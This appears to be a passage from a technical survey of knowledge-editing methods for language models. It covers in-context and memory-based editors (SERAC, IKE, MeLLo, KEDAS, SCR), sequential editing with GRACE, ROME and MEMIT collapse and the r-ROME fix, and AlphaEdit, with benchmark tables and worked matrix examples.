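
$$a_t = \sum_{j\le t}\alpha_{tj}\,v_j$$

Here $v_j$ is the content taken from token $j$, and $\alpha_{tj}$ is its relevance to token $t$. If the prompt states that Australia's capital is Cairns and then asks for the capital, the sum includes content from the "Cairns" tokens. When their $\alpha$ is large, the model answers "Cairns". The feed-forward layers still contribute what the model learned in training, so "Canberra" remains a possible answer. Without the statement in the prompt, the sum no longer includes those tokens, and the model answers "Canberra" again.

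### SERAC: a second model answers the edited questions

In 2022, it wasn't safe to assume that a model would follow a fact in its prompt. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, therefore built an editor, SERAC, that doesn't rely on the original model for this. SERAC stores each edit as text. When a question arrives, a small network called a scope classifier estimates, for every stored edit, the probability that the edit affects the answer. If the highest probability is at least one half, SERAC passes that edit and the question to a separate "counterfactual model". Otherwise the original model answers as usual:

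$$\tilde f(x) = \begin{cases} h(z^*, x) & \text{if } g(z^*, x) \ge 0.5 \\ f(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $g$ is the classifier, $h$ the counterfactual model, $f$ the original model and $z^*$ the edit with the highest score. The classifier learns from pairs of edits and questions, labelled by whether the edit applies. The counterfactual model learns to answer correctly when given the right edit. Neither needs the original model's weights, so one trained editor can serve several models.

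Mitchell and colleagues tested ten edits at a time on a T5 model with 770 million parameters. On ordinary zsRE questions, SERAC's edit success was 0.986 and MEND's was 0.823. On a harder version they built, with true-or-false questions and questions about what follows from the edit, SERAC scored 0.913 and MEND scored 0.478.

One baseline used the same classifier as SERAC to find the edit but gave it to the original model. It scored only 0.278 on the harder questions, so finding the right edit helped little when the model couldn't apply it. SERAC's weaker component was its classifier, which recognized only 85.5% of the hard questions that an edit should affect. The counterfactual model answered 98.7% of all such questions correctly when given the edit.

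SERAC needs a large set of example edits for training. Its counterfactual model answers the edited questions, and in this test that model was a much smaller T5 that had learned fewer facts than the original model.

### IKE: examples that show when a new fact applies

Larger models are better at picking up a task from examples in the prompt, an ability called in-context learning. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?*, used it to dispense with SERAC's second model. Their method, IKE, shows the model some worked edits before the real one. The following short prompt uses their format with invented facts:

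```
New Fact: The capital of Peru is Cusco.
Prompt: The capital of Peru is Cusco.

New Fact: The capital of Norway is Bergen.
Prompt: Norway has its capital in Bergen.

New Fact: The capital of Kenya is Mombasa.
Prompt: The capital of Egypt is Cairo.

New Fact: The capital of Australia is Cairns.
Prompt: Australia's capital city is
```

The Peru example is a "copy" demonstration, which repeats the new fact. The Norway example is an "update", which expresses the new fact in different words. The Kenya example is a "retain", in which the question is about something else and the answer stays the same. The last two lines contain the actual edit and the question, which the model should complete with "Cairns". A full IKE prompt has 32 demonstrations, with copy, update and retain in the ratio 1:3:4. IKE picks them from a bank of other edits by similarity to the new one.

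Zheng and colleagues tested single CounterFact edits on GPT-J and on OPT, a 2022 model with 175 billion parameters. The figures are percentages of prompts passed under CounterFact's lenient scoring rule.

| Model | Method | Reliability | Generalization | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | No edit | 16.2 | 15.9 | 83.2 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 100.0 | 99.6 | 78.5 |
| GPT-J | New fact alone | 99.7 | 91.0 | 37.9 |
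| GPT-J | IKE | 100.0 | 95.2 | 77.0 |
| OPT | No edit | 12.6 | 14.3 | 86.9 |
| OPT | New fact alone | 99.6 | 94.1 | 32.3 |
| OPT | IKE | 100.0 | 98.8 | 85.1 |

When the prompt contained only the new fact, both models tended to repeat the new object for other subjects too. Adding the demonstrations largely fixed this. When Zheng and colleagues left out the retain examples on GPT-J, the neighbourhood score fell to 11.5%. Leaving out the update examples lowered generalization to 73.8%, while leaving out the copy examples made little difference.

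IKE's neighbourhood score probably overstates how well it leaves unrelated facts alone, though. The similarity search compares the old and new answers as well as the prompts, so an edit from French to English is likely to retrieve other edits from French to English. Their retain examples end in "French", which is also the correct answer to the neighbourhood prompts. The probabilities fit this explanation. On these prompts, unedited GPT-J gave the old answer a probability 7.4 percentage points higher than the new one. An edit that left unrelated answers alone would have kept the gap near 7.4 points, but with IKE it was 35.2. With randomly chosen demonstrations, the neighbourhood score was only 45.0%.

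IKE also suppressed old answers less than ROME did. ROME more than halved the old answer's probability for 99.3% of facts, and IKE for 50.5%. Weaker suppression is a drawback when correcting an error but can help when a fact changes over time. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-J the names of successive holders of the same post, with dates, and then asked about the earliest. With IKE, the right name kept 88% of the probability it had when they first added that fact, compared with 0.08% with ROME. But IKE's prompt still contained the earliest fact, so the model only had to find it there.

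*Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reran IKE on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, using ZsRE. Reliability and generalization were both above 99%, but locality was 64.1% and portability 70.8%. Researchers are still adjusting the demonstrations to balance these measures better. *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025) warns that too many retain examples can push a model back to its outdated answer, and trains a retriever to vary the number of examples with the question. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains for reliability, generalization and locality together.

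### MeLLo: checking each step against the stored edits

IKE's tests supplied the right edit with every question. Someone maintaining a model with thousands of edits can't do that, and GPT-J's 2,048-token prompt was too short to hold them all. Newer models accept much longer prompts, but including every edit makes each question slower and more expensive to answer, and most of the text is irrelevant. The practical solution is to store the edits and search for the ones relevant to each question.

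Questions that take several steps make the search harder, because they may not name the subject of the edit. *MQuAKE* introduced a method for this, MeLLo, along with its benchmark. MeLLo prompts the model to split the question into simpler ones and answer the first from its weights. It then fetches the stored edit most similar to that question and has the model check whether the edit contradicts its answer. If it does, the model adopts the edit. The model then moves on to the next step. The table shows how MeLLo answers a question about the capital of the country where Ivanka Trump's husband is a citizen, after an edit that makes him Canadian.

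| Simpler question | Answer from the weights | Edit fetched | Answer kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is Ivanka Trump's husband? | Jared Kushner | David Cameron's wife is Samantha Cameron | Jared Kushner |
| Which country is Kushner a citizen of? | United States | Kushner is a citizen of Canada | Canada |
| What is the capital of Canada? | Ottawa | The capital of the United States is Seattle | Ottawa |

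The search always returns an edit, so in the first and third steps the model has to identify the returned edit as irrelevant. The second search finds the relevant edit only because the first step produced Kushner's name.

The percentages below are for the set of false facts in MQuAKE, in the version its authors corrected in September 2024. The column headings give the number of cases whose edits were in the memory together, and each case has up to four edits.

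| Model | Method | 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 11.8 | 10.5 | 7.9 | 5.4 |
| GPT-J | MeLLo | 38.9 | 20.3 | 15.6 | 14.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | MeLLo | 52.1 | 35.3 | 31.8 | 30.9 |

With one case at a time, ROME scored 19.9%, better than MEMIT, but MeLLo scored about twice as high, at 38.9%. That nearly matches unedited GPT-J's 39.5% on the original questions, so with few edits the new facts were hardly more difficult than the old ones. MeLLo's advantage shrank as its memory filled. On facts that had changed in the real world, its accuracy with GPT-3.5 fell much less, from 91.1% with one case to 85.5% with all 1,868.

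*RIPPLECOT* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) combined IKE's examples with MeLLo's step-by-step approach. Each of its demonstrations contains a new fact, a question, the reasoning from one to the other, and the answer. Given one case at a time, GPT-J answered 81.7% of the MQuAKE questions correctly. The demonstrations came from MQuAKE itself, which may have helped. On RippleEdits, the same model scored 47.5%, slightly below ROME's 48.4% in the same comparison.

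### Fetching the wrong fact and ignoring the right one

A system that looks up edits in a store can get a question about an edited fact wrong because the search misses the edit or because the model doesn't use it properly. If the system fetches the right edit for a share $r$ of these questions, and the model answers a share $u$ of those correctly, accuracy is $r \times u$, ignoring lucky guesses.

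Suppose that 1,000 questions each depend on one edit, with $r = 0.90$ and $u = 0.80$. The search misses the edit for 100 questions. Of the remaining 900, the model ignores or misuses the edit in 180 and answers 720 correctly. Halving the search errors would raise the number of correct answers to 760, while halving the model's errors would raise it to 810. If each question needed two edits and the errors were independent, accuracy would be $0.72^2$, or 52%.

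Edits can also change the answers to unrelated questions. If the system fetches an edit for 100 of 1,000 unrelated questions and the model wrongly applies it in 30% of those cases, 30 answers change that should have stayed the same. A model that follows its prompt more readily will ignore fewer correct edits, but it may also apply more irrelevant ones.

On edited questions, MeLLo with GPT-3.5 often failed to retrieve the necessary edits and often answered incorrectly even when it had them. With 3,000 cases in memory, it retrieved every necessary edit in 59.7% of cases and answered 30.9% of all cases correctly. Assuming it failed every case with a missing edit, it answered about 52% of the remaining cases correctly. The text of *MQuAKE* gives 73.1% for this figure, but that would make the overall accuracy at least 43.6%, so it probably predates the correction. With a single case in memory,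 the same calculation gives 59%. A larger memory therefore mainly makes retrieval worse, but many errors would remain even with perfect retrieval. Some of those errors come from splitting the question badly or getting an unedited fact wrong, rather than from ignoring an edit.

### KEDAS and SCR

Two designs from 2025 try to reduce these errors in different ways. *Aligning Language Models with Real-time Knowledge Editing* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced KEDAS, which trains the model to use retrieved edits. The training happens once, before any edit, and stores the result in a small set of removable extra weights (a LoRA adapter). The training prompts include up to three unneeded edits so that the model learns to cope with imperfect retrieval.

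After that, adding an edit changes only the memory. KEDAS stores each edit as a question with its answer, as a statement, and as a statement that uses another name for the key term, so that more wordings of a question will match it. For each question, it fetches the eight most similar entries, and a small trained classifier discards those it classifies as irrelevant. If any remain, KEDAS adds up to three to the prompt and switches the adapter on. Otherwise, it leaves the adapter off and gives the original model only the question.

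Tang and colleagues tested KEDAS on older benchmarks and on CRAFT, their new collection of Chinese economic statistics and company accounts. CRAFT tests locality with questions about the same quantity in another year, and portability with calculations that combine two edits, such as working out a company's debt ratio from its assets and liabilities. Without edits, a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters could answer at most 0.3% of the CRAFT questions, so prior knowledge can't explain its success after editing. The table gives that model's scores after the full sequence of edits. LTE, a 2024 method, also trains a model to use retrieved edits but sends every question through the trained version.

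| Test | Method | Reliability | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | IKE | 98.5 | 43.5 | 64.4 |
| ZsRE | LTE | 99.6 | 55.5 | 66.7 |
| ZsRE | KEDAS | 99.6 | 90.5 | 71.4 |
| WikiData, false facts | IKE | 91.3 | 53.7 | 61.4 |
| WikiData, false facts | LTE | 98.3 | 59.3 | 73.4 |
| WikiData, false facts | KEDAS | 98.3 | 69.2 | 77.4 |
| CRAFT, statistics | IKE | 99.8 | 5.5 | 43.0 |
| CRAFT, statistics | LTE | 97.9 | 5.4 | 68.6 |
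| CRAFT, statistics | KEDAS | 99.8 | 100.0 | 81.2 |
| CRAFT, company accounts | IKE | 100.0 | 27.5 | 40.7 |
| CRAFT, company accounts | LTE | 80.7 | 27.9 | 50.2 |
| CRAFT, company accounts | KEDAS | 99.9 | 62.5 | 56.0 |

KEDAS's largest gains are in locality, and they come from a classifier that decides when not to edit. When Tang and colleagues removed the classifier, locality on the CRAFT statistics fell from 100% to 5.4%, while reliability and portability stayed the same. Portability fell from 81.2% to 71.0% when they stopped storing each edit in several forms.

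The perfect locality score warrants some caution because the classifier had been trained on other questions from CRAFT, including locality questions of the same type. Even so, locality reached only 62.5% on the company accounts. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that KEDAS depends heavily on this classifier.

Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR), described in *Knowledge Updating?* (He, Song and Sun, 2025), involves no training and keeps new facts as ordinary text. A retriever picks out the passages most similar to the question, and the language model is then prompted to judge whether they are relevant. If it judges that they are, it answers with the passages in its prompt. Otherwise, it answers without them. Updating the system only requires adding or replacing text, but SCR requires an extra call to the model before the answer.

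### Is this editing or retrieval?

An obvious objection to these methods is that they don't edit the model, since the weights still contain the old fact and a search engine supplies the new one. SCR is hard to distinguish from the many systems that already look up documents before they answer.

Researchers haven't agreed on a definition of knowledge editing that settles whether in-context editing counts. Gupta and colleagues define knowledge editing as changing what a model's parameters store, but list in-context editing, which adds knowledge "temporarily", as one of its two main kinds. *MQuAKE* requires an edited model to use its new facts "internally", yet MeLLo, the method it proposes, keeps them in an external memory. He, Song and Sun first presented SCR as an alternative to model editing. Two months later, *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2025),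 by He, Song and colleagues, classed it as a knowledge editing method. Researchers also disagree about how in-context editing relates to memory-based editing. Gupta and colleagues count SERAC, which uses an external memory, as in-context editing, while *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) treats in-context editing as a kind of memory-based editing.

Supporters of editing through the prompt argue that users care about a model's answers. Mitchell and colleagues define an edit by behaviour, as a change to only the answers that the new fact affects. On that definition, the edited "model" can be the whole system, including its memory and search, and all four standard scores apply unchanged. Anyone can read an edit stored as text, and deleting it restores the old behaviour exactly.

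This reply is convincing for keeping a deployed assistant up to date, provided that the tests include finding the relevant fact. He et al. point out that IKE and the "Imagine that" prompt are given the right fact, which makes their scores an idealized upper range for a real system. SERAC, MeLLo, KEDAS and SCR have to find the fact, so their results are a fairer comparison with weight edits.

Editing through the prompt is not enough when the weights themselves matter. Someone who downloads an open model without the memory of edits gets the old facts. If an edit is meant to remove private or dangerous information, a line in the prompt leaves that information in place for anyone who can run the model without the line. An edited fact that becomes relevant only partway through the model's reasoning can also go unused, because a search based on the original question may never fetch it. MeLLo avoids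 this by searching at every step, but only for steps that the model writes out.

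## 2022–2024: What happens after many edits in a row

Corrections to a deployed model rarely arrive all at once. Users report errors at different times, so each edit to the weights acts on a model that earlier edits have already changed. Neither single-edit scores nor batch scores measure the effect of successive edits.

*Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) treated repeated editing as a separate task, called lifelong model editing. A deployed model receives a stream of inputs, and whenever it makes a mistake, the editor gets that input and the right answer. The editor doesn't get the paraphrases, practice edits or original training data that trained editors such as MEND need. After hundreds or thousands of edits, the model should answer both the latest input and the earlier ones correctly, and behave as before on its original data.

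### GRACE: a codebook with a radius around each edit

Their editor, GRACE, leaves the weights alone and adds a codebook to one layer. Each entry has a key $k_i$, a value $v_i$ and a radius $\epsilon_i$. The key is the vector that entered the layer when the model made the mistake. The value is a replacement for the layer's output, and GRACE finds it with 100 steps of gradient descent so that the model gives the right answer. For a new input, GRACE looks up the nearest key and checks whether the input falls within its radius:

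$$h^{l} = \begin{cases} v_i & \text{if } d(h^{l-1}, k_i) < \epsilon_i \\ f^{l}(h^{l-1}) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $h^{l-1}$ is the vector entering the layer, $f^l$ is the original layer and $d$ is ordinary distance.

Suppose new keys start with a radius of 1, and a new mistake lies 1.5 away from an existing key of that radius. A new key's region would overlap the existing one. If both inputs should get the same answer, GRACE enlarges the existing region to a radius of 2 and adds no key. If they should get different answers, it adds a key and gives both keys a radius of 0.75, half the distance between them.

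Hartvigsen and colleagues made 1,000 zsRE edits to a T5 model with 60 million parameters. They also made 1,392 edits to GPT-2 XL, replacing false sentences in generated biographies with sentences from Wikipedia. The T5 scores measure word overlap with the right answer, so higher is better. The GPT-2 XL scores are perplexities, where lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/16 would have a perplexity of 16.

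| Method | T5: original test | T5: all edits | GPT-2 XL: web text | GPT-2 XL: all edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.72 | 0.31 | 16.0 | 132.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.56 | 0.82 | 1,449.3 | 28.1 |
| Fine-tuning with periodic retraining on past edits | 0.27 | 0.99 | 2,394.3 | 35.3 |
| MEND | 0.25 | 0.27 | 1,369.8 | 1,754.9 |
| ROME | – | – | 30.3 | 103.8 |
| GRACE | 0.69 | 0.96 | 15.8 | 7.1 |

GRACE protects unrelated answers by passing any input outside every entry's radius through the original layer, which leaves the model's output unchanged. An entry can damage other entries only by shrinking a neighbour's radius. Deleting an entry removes its value without changing the model's weights.

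The same rule limits generalization, because a paraphrase gets the new answer only if its vector is close to the vector for the original wording. In a text generator, GRACE replaces the output only at the prompt's last token, where the vector depends on the phrasing as well as the subject. A larger radius covers more paraphrases but also more unrelated inputs. Generalization also depends on which layer is edited. With a small radius, edits to the deepest T5 block that Hartvigsen and colleagues tried didn't generalize at all.

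Hartvigsen and colleagues saw generalization in a run of 3,000 edits, where scores on held-out rephrasings rose steadily. But the edits in that run included other rephrasings of the same questions, so GRACE had often stored several wordings of a question by the time it was tested on a new one. This may explain why GRACE did so much worse on UniEdit, where its score on paraphrases and consequences was almost the same as the unedited model's. Hartvigsen and colleagues acknowledge that GRACE edits each behaviour in isolation. If an edit changes the model's answer about the latest pandemic in the United States from swine flu to COVID, its answer about the second-to-last pandemic stays the same.

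### A second edit to the same matrix

Editors that change the weights have no radius to contain an edit. The two-by-two example from the account of ROME shows what a second edit can do. The first edit made the key (1,0) return (0,1), but it also changed the output for a similar key, (0.8, 0.6), from (0.8, 0.6) to (0, 1.4). Suppose someone notices the error and uses ROME again to restore the old output, with $C$ still the identity matrix. The gap between the wanted and current outputs is (0.8, −0.8), and the key has length 1, so the new matrix is

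$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0.8\\-0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.64&0.48\\0.36&0.52\end{pmatrix}$$

The key (0.8, 0.6) now returns (0.8, 0.6) again. But the key (1,0) now returns (0.64, 0.36) instead of (0,1), so the correction has undone 64% of the first edit. The key (0,1), which nobody meant to edit, now returns (0.48, 0.52).

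The two keys overlap, so ROME again applies 0.8 of the edit to the other key. The matrix $C$ can't prevent this, because ROME estimates it only once and doesn't add the keys of earlier edits.

One matrix satisfies both edits, with rows (0, 1.33) and (1, −0.33), but it is further from the original than the matrix after either edit. Measured by the square root of the sum of squared changes, the distance is 1.41 after the first edit, 0.85 after the second and 2.36 for the matrix that keeps both. Storing different values under similar keys therefore requires large weights.

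*Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) generalizes this interference mathematically, deriving that continued editing disturbs both original knowledge and earlier edits. The amount of disturbance depends on how much a model's representations of different facts overlap. Measured overlaps in real models centred on zero but had heavy tails, so most pairs of facts should barely interfere, while a few should interfere strongly. Overlap clearly decreased with model size, which suggests that larger models may be easier to edit repeatedly.

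The example shows interference, but its second edit brought the matrix closer to the original, while researchers found that the weights of real models moved steadily further from their original values. Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, tracked a GPT-2 XL matrix during ROME edits. After one edit, 20.0% of its weights had changed by more than 7.7% of their original value. After 15 edits, 72.8% had, and the total change was about seven times as large as after the first edit.

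### Gradual forgetting, then collapse

In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J one fact at a time, using four random samples of 1,000 CounterFact facts for ROME and longer runs for MEMIT. No subject appeared twice, so no edit contradicted an earlier one. As the edits accumulated, the researchers measured whether each new edit worked, how many successful earlier edits the model had lost, and how well the model did on four language tasks. The tasks were judging sentiment, recognizing paraphrases, drawing inferences and judging grammar, with 200 examples each.

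zsRE was avoided because its edits often worked only for questions. About 70% of edits that worked for a question failed when the model had to complete a statement instead. For example, after an edit giving Martha Neumark's year of birth as 1904, GPT-2 XL continued "Martha Neumark was born on" with a date in 1869.

With ROME, nearly every new edit succeeded at first, but the neighbourhood score and the scores on the language tasks declined. The model also slowly lost earlier edits, although each was about a different subject. Gupta and colleagues call this gradual forgetting. Then, somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits depending on the sample, a single edit made the model lose the earlier edits, fail all four tasks and stop accepting new edits. They call this catastrophic forgetting. When GPT-J was asked after such an edit which network had aired *The Tonight Show*, it filled its answer with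 repetitions of "CBS".

MEMIT lasted longer than ROME, collapsing after about 1,400 edits on GPT-J and about 4,000 on GPT-2 XL. Its edits didn't always succeed, but GPT-J forgot only about a third as many of them as with ROME. GPT-J kept its scores on the language tasks until it collapsed, while GPT-2 XL lost the ability to recognize paraphrases long before its collapse. Of the two comparison methods, capped fine-tuning could always install the newest fact but quickly lost the older ones, and MEND had lost all its earlier edits before the hundredth edit.

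Gupta and colleagues explain both phases by the distance between the edited layer's weights and their original values. The other layers were trained to work with the original layer. As the edited layer moves further from its original weights, its output becomes less compatible with the other layers, and a sudden jump in distance makes that output unusable. The timing fits this explanation, since the distance rose gradually and then spiked when the model collapsed.

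With ROME, a single edit could make a model collapse, regardless of the edits before it. When Gupta and colleagues took a fact that had triggered a collapse and made it the first edit to a fresh model, that model collapsed too. These "disabling edits" moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as normal edits did. Facts that triggered a collapse under MEMIT didn't cause one when edited first, so MEMIT's collapses came from the accumulation of edits.

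### Why one ROME edit could disable a model

In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) searched systematically for single edits that disable a model. They applied each CounterFact edit to an unedited copy of the model and counted a collapse when perplexity on ordinary text exceeded 1,000. Of 21,919 ROME edits, 77 broke GPT-2 XL, 85 broke GPT-J and 21 broke the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

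Harmful facts are too rare to noticeably change average scores but common enough to ruin a long sequence of edits. If they turn up at random on GPT-J, a run of 100 edits has a 32% chance of including at least one, and a run of 1,000 has a 98% chance. This fits the range in which Gupta and colleagues saw ROME collapse.

Locality scores could miss the damage. When ROME changed the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL got a perfect locality score, but its perplexity rose from 68 to 6,275 and it scored 54.6% on a test of physical common sense where guessing gets 50%. An edit moving Vanderbilt University to Toronto scored zero for locality but did not worsen the model's perplexity or common sense. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend checking perplexity after each edit, since it tracks performance on other tasks and takes far less time to measure.

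On GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, nearly all the harmful edits were about a subject with a one-word name at the start of the prompt, as in "Canada is a part of the NATO".

Gupta and colleagues had called disabling edits a fundamental limitation of ROME. Two of them soon found that the cause was a mistake in its code. ROME's formula uses one key $k_*$ throughout, which is an average over prompts with different random texts in front. As Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, discovered, the published code used this average in some places and the key from the bare prompt, $k^o$, in others:

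$$\Delta_{\text{code}} = \frac{(v_* - Wk^{o})\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k^{o}}$$

When both keys are the same, the denominator is always positive and is close to zero only if the key is very small, but with two different keys it can be close to zero for keys of any size. For example, if $C$ is the identity, an average key of (1, 0) and a bare key of (0.01, 1) give a denominator of 0.01 instead of 1, which makes the update a hundred times larger.

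For most facts the two keys were similar, so the mistake did little harm. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) explains why some facts were different. On GPT-J, the denominator averaged 12.78 for normal edits and 0.04 for edits that disabled the model. The first token of a prompt has nothing before it to attend to, and in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J its vectors differ greatly from those of later tokens. A one-word subject at the start of a prompt therefore has an unusual bare key, but its average key over the random texts is ordinary.

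Llama 2 was mostly unaffected because it puts a special token before every prompt, and removing that token made it vulnerable too. The 21 edits that did disable it were mostly about names ending in a full stop, such as "Clint Murchison, Jr.", and Yang and colleagues couldn't explain these failures.

The fix is to use the average key everywhere. *Rebuilding ROME* calls the corrected version r-ROME and compares it with the original on 5,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J. Scores are the percentage of prompts passed under the lenient rule, where guessing gets 50%.

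| Version | Edits | Reliability | Generalization | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ROME | One at a time, model restored | 99.9 | 96.3 | 75.8 |
| r-ROME | One at a time, model restored | 99.7 | 99.1 | 80.6 |
| Original ROME | All in sequence | 62.4 | 59.1 | 52.1 |
| r-ROME | All in sequence | 97.9 | 96.2 | 59.5 |

After the repair, the model kept nearly all 5,000 edits and no longer collapsed. But its neighbourhood score dropped 21 points to 59.5%, and on neighbourhood prompts the right answer was on average only 0.16 percentage points more probable than the wrong one. *Rebuilding ROME* reports that performance on other tasks also still declines with many edits, so the coding mistake explains the sudden collapses but not the gradual forgetting.

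With the repair, the formerly harmful edits no longer raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity much above its original level, but only 5.2% of them succeeded. The editor had stored each new fact under the average key, while the test prompt began with the subject and so produced the unusual key. When Yang and colleagues put random text before each test prompt, all these edits succeeded, though they still worked on only 16.9% of paraphrases.

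### Damage to general abilities

Gu and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL and the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA and Llama 2 on eight tasks, including arithmetic, summarization, dialogue and answering questions about a passage. The zsRE edits they made were unrelated to these tasks. With ROME, scores fluctuated but trended downwards as edits accumulated. A single edit with Knowledge Neurons, which changes less than 1% of the weights, cut LLaMA's scores to nearly zero on every task. With MEND and MEMIT, larger batches of edits usually did more damage, even when applied in a single update.

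Gu and colleagues attribute the loss of abilities to overfitting to the edited facts. They support this by showing that setting the smaller relative changes in each update to zero preserves more of the model's abilities on most tasks. This suggests that the size of the change matters, but doesn't explain how changing a matrix damages arithmetic. One hypothesis, from Nishi and colleagues' work on rings of entities, is that an edit distorts the arrangement of related concepts that the model's reasoning depends on.

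Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, give the most detailed figures on when the decline starts. They made CounterFact edits one at a time and tested the models on several benchmarks. The table shows the accuracy of two 7-billion-parameter models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Before editing, Llama 2 scored 45.9% and Mistral 62.3%. PMET is another locate-and-edit method.

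| Editor | Model | 10 edits | 20 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Llama 2 | 45.7 | 44.2 | 27.0 | 0.1 | – |
| ROME | Mistral | 62.3 | 61.5 | 38.6 | 0.0 | – |
| MEMIT | Llama 2 | 45.7 | 45.8 | 45.7 | 44.3 | 0.0 |
| MEMIT | Mistral | 62.6 | 62.5 | 62.1 | 24.6 | 0.0 |
| PMET | Llama 2 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 |
| PMET | Mistral | 62.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MEND | Llama 2 | 45.7 | 45.8 | 45.9 | 45.8 | 45.7 |
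| GRACE | Llama 2 | 42.7 | 38.2 | 24.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Guessing would score about 25%, so a score of zero means the model no longer gives usable answers. Llama 2 correctly solved an arithmetic problem whose answer is 366 after 10 ROME edits, but answered 9 after 50 edits and repeated the number 4 over and over after 100. After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, models returned empty strings or random characters.

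Li and colleagues conclude that most editors are safe for a few dozen edits at most. The exact number is doubtful because other experiments on the same Llama 2 model gave different results. Yang and colleagues applied 107 ordinary CounterFact edits with ROME and found almost no damage, with perplexity rising from 37.3 to 37.5. Disabling edits are too rare on Llama 2 to explain the difference, since a random run of 100 has only about a 9% chance of including one. Yang and colleagues also found that MEND ruined the model within 107 edits, but the table shows no harm after 1,000. Li and colleagues didn't focus on whether the edits held, and an editor that changes almost nothing would also preserve MMLU scores. They warn that results depend heavily on each editor's settings.

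The GRACE scores are the strangest, because GRACE never changes the weights and should not affect the model's answers to exam questions unless its radii are far too large. At least one figure in that set must be wrong, because it shows Llama 2 solving 88.6% of grade-school arithmetic problems after 20 edits, up from 14.4% before editing.

Li and colleagues also report that models trained to follow instructions decline more slowly. On Mistral, the instruction-tuned version kept 77% of its original MMLU score after 50 ROME edits, compared with 62% for the base version. The evidence from Llama 2 is weaker because the ROME scores listed for its chat version almost exactly match those of the base version, even in arithmetic, where the unedited models were six points apart. Li and colleagues may have edited the base model both times by mistake.

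Their tests of model size used the Pythia family, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Larger models declined more slowly under ROME, while size made no clear difference under MEMIT. But these models scored only about 25% on MMLU before any edit, so they had little measurable knowledge to lose.

Scores on two safety tests, one for truthfulness and one for recognizing toxic text, fell somewhat after a few dozen edits. With many editing methods, the scores rose again by 100 edits, which Li and colleagues attribute to the edits disrupting the model. The toxicity test has only two possible labels, so a model whose answers no longer depend on the text can still score near 50%, higher than some working models.

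## 2024–2026: Editors designed for long sequences of edits

Several newer editors are designed to limit the damage that ROME and MEMIT do to a model over a long sequence of edits. AlphaEdit restricts the directions in which an update can change the weights. WISE and HoReN store edits separately from the original weights, while RLEdit and UltraEdit rescale the gradients used to compute each update. Some of these editors can still install new facts after hundreds of thousands of edits, but researchers disagree about how much of the original model remains intact by then.

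### AlphaEdit: changing only the free directions

An update $\Delta$ leaves a layer's output for a key $k$ unchanged if $\Delta k = 0$. AlphaEdit builds this condition into the update. It takes the keys of facts that the model should keep, finds the directions that those keys don't use (their null space), and projects each update onto those directions. If $P$ is the projection, then $Pk = 0$ for every protected key, so

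$$(\Delta P)\,k = \Delta\,(Pk) = 0$$

The two-by-two example shows what protection gains and what it costs. The first edit made the key (1,0) return (0,1). An ordinary ROME update then corrected the output for (0.8, 0.6) but undid 64% of the first edit. Suppose the editor protects the key (1,0) during the second edit. The only free direction is (0,1), so the projection reduces the key (0.8, 0.6) to (0, 0.6). The gap to close is still (0.8, −0.8), and the smallest change that closes it is

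$$\begin{pmatrix}0.8\\-0.8\end{pmatrix}\frac{\begin{pmatrix}0&0.6\end{pmatrix}}{0.6^2}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1.33\\0&-1.33\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat W=\begin{pmatrix}0&1.33\\1&-0.33\end{pmatrix}$$

Both edits now hold, but the update has a norm of 1.89, compared with 1.13 without protection. Only 0.6 of the key's length lies in the free direction, so the update must be 1/0.6 times as large. If only a tenth were free, the update would need to be ten times as large. The unprotected key (0,1) now returns (1.33, −0.33), which is further from its original output than after the ordinary update.

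Real layers have thousands of dimensions, so they have much more room, but the same problem appears in practice. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the size of each update during 20,000 ZsRE edits to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and AlphaEdit's updates grew steadily.

AlphaEdit also penalizes large updates, and Ren and colleagues compared two strengths of this penalty on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. With the weaker penalty, 87% of ZsRE edits succeeded when each was made on its own, but only 37% held after the full sequence. With a penalty ten times as strong, 65% succeeded on their own and 67% held after the sequence. On Llama 2 and Mistral, almost no edits survived the sequence at either strength.

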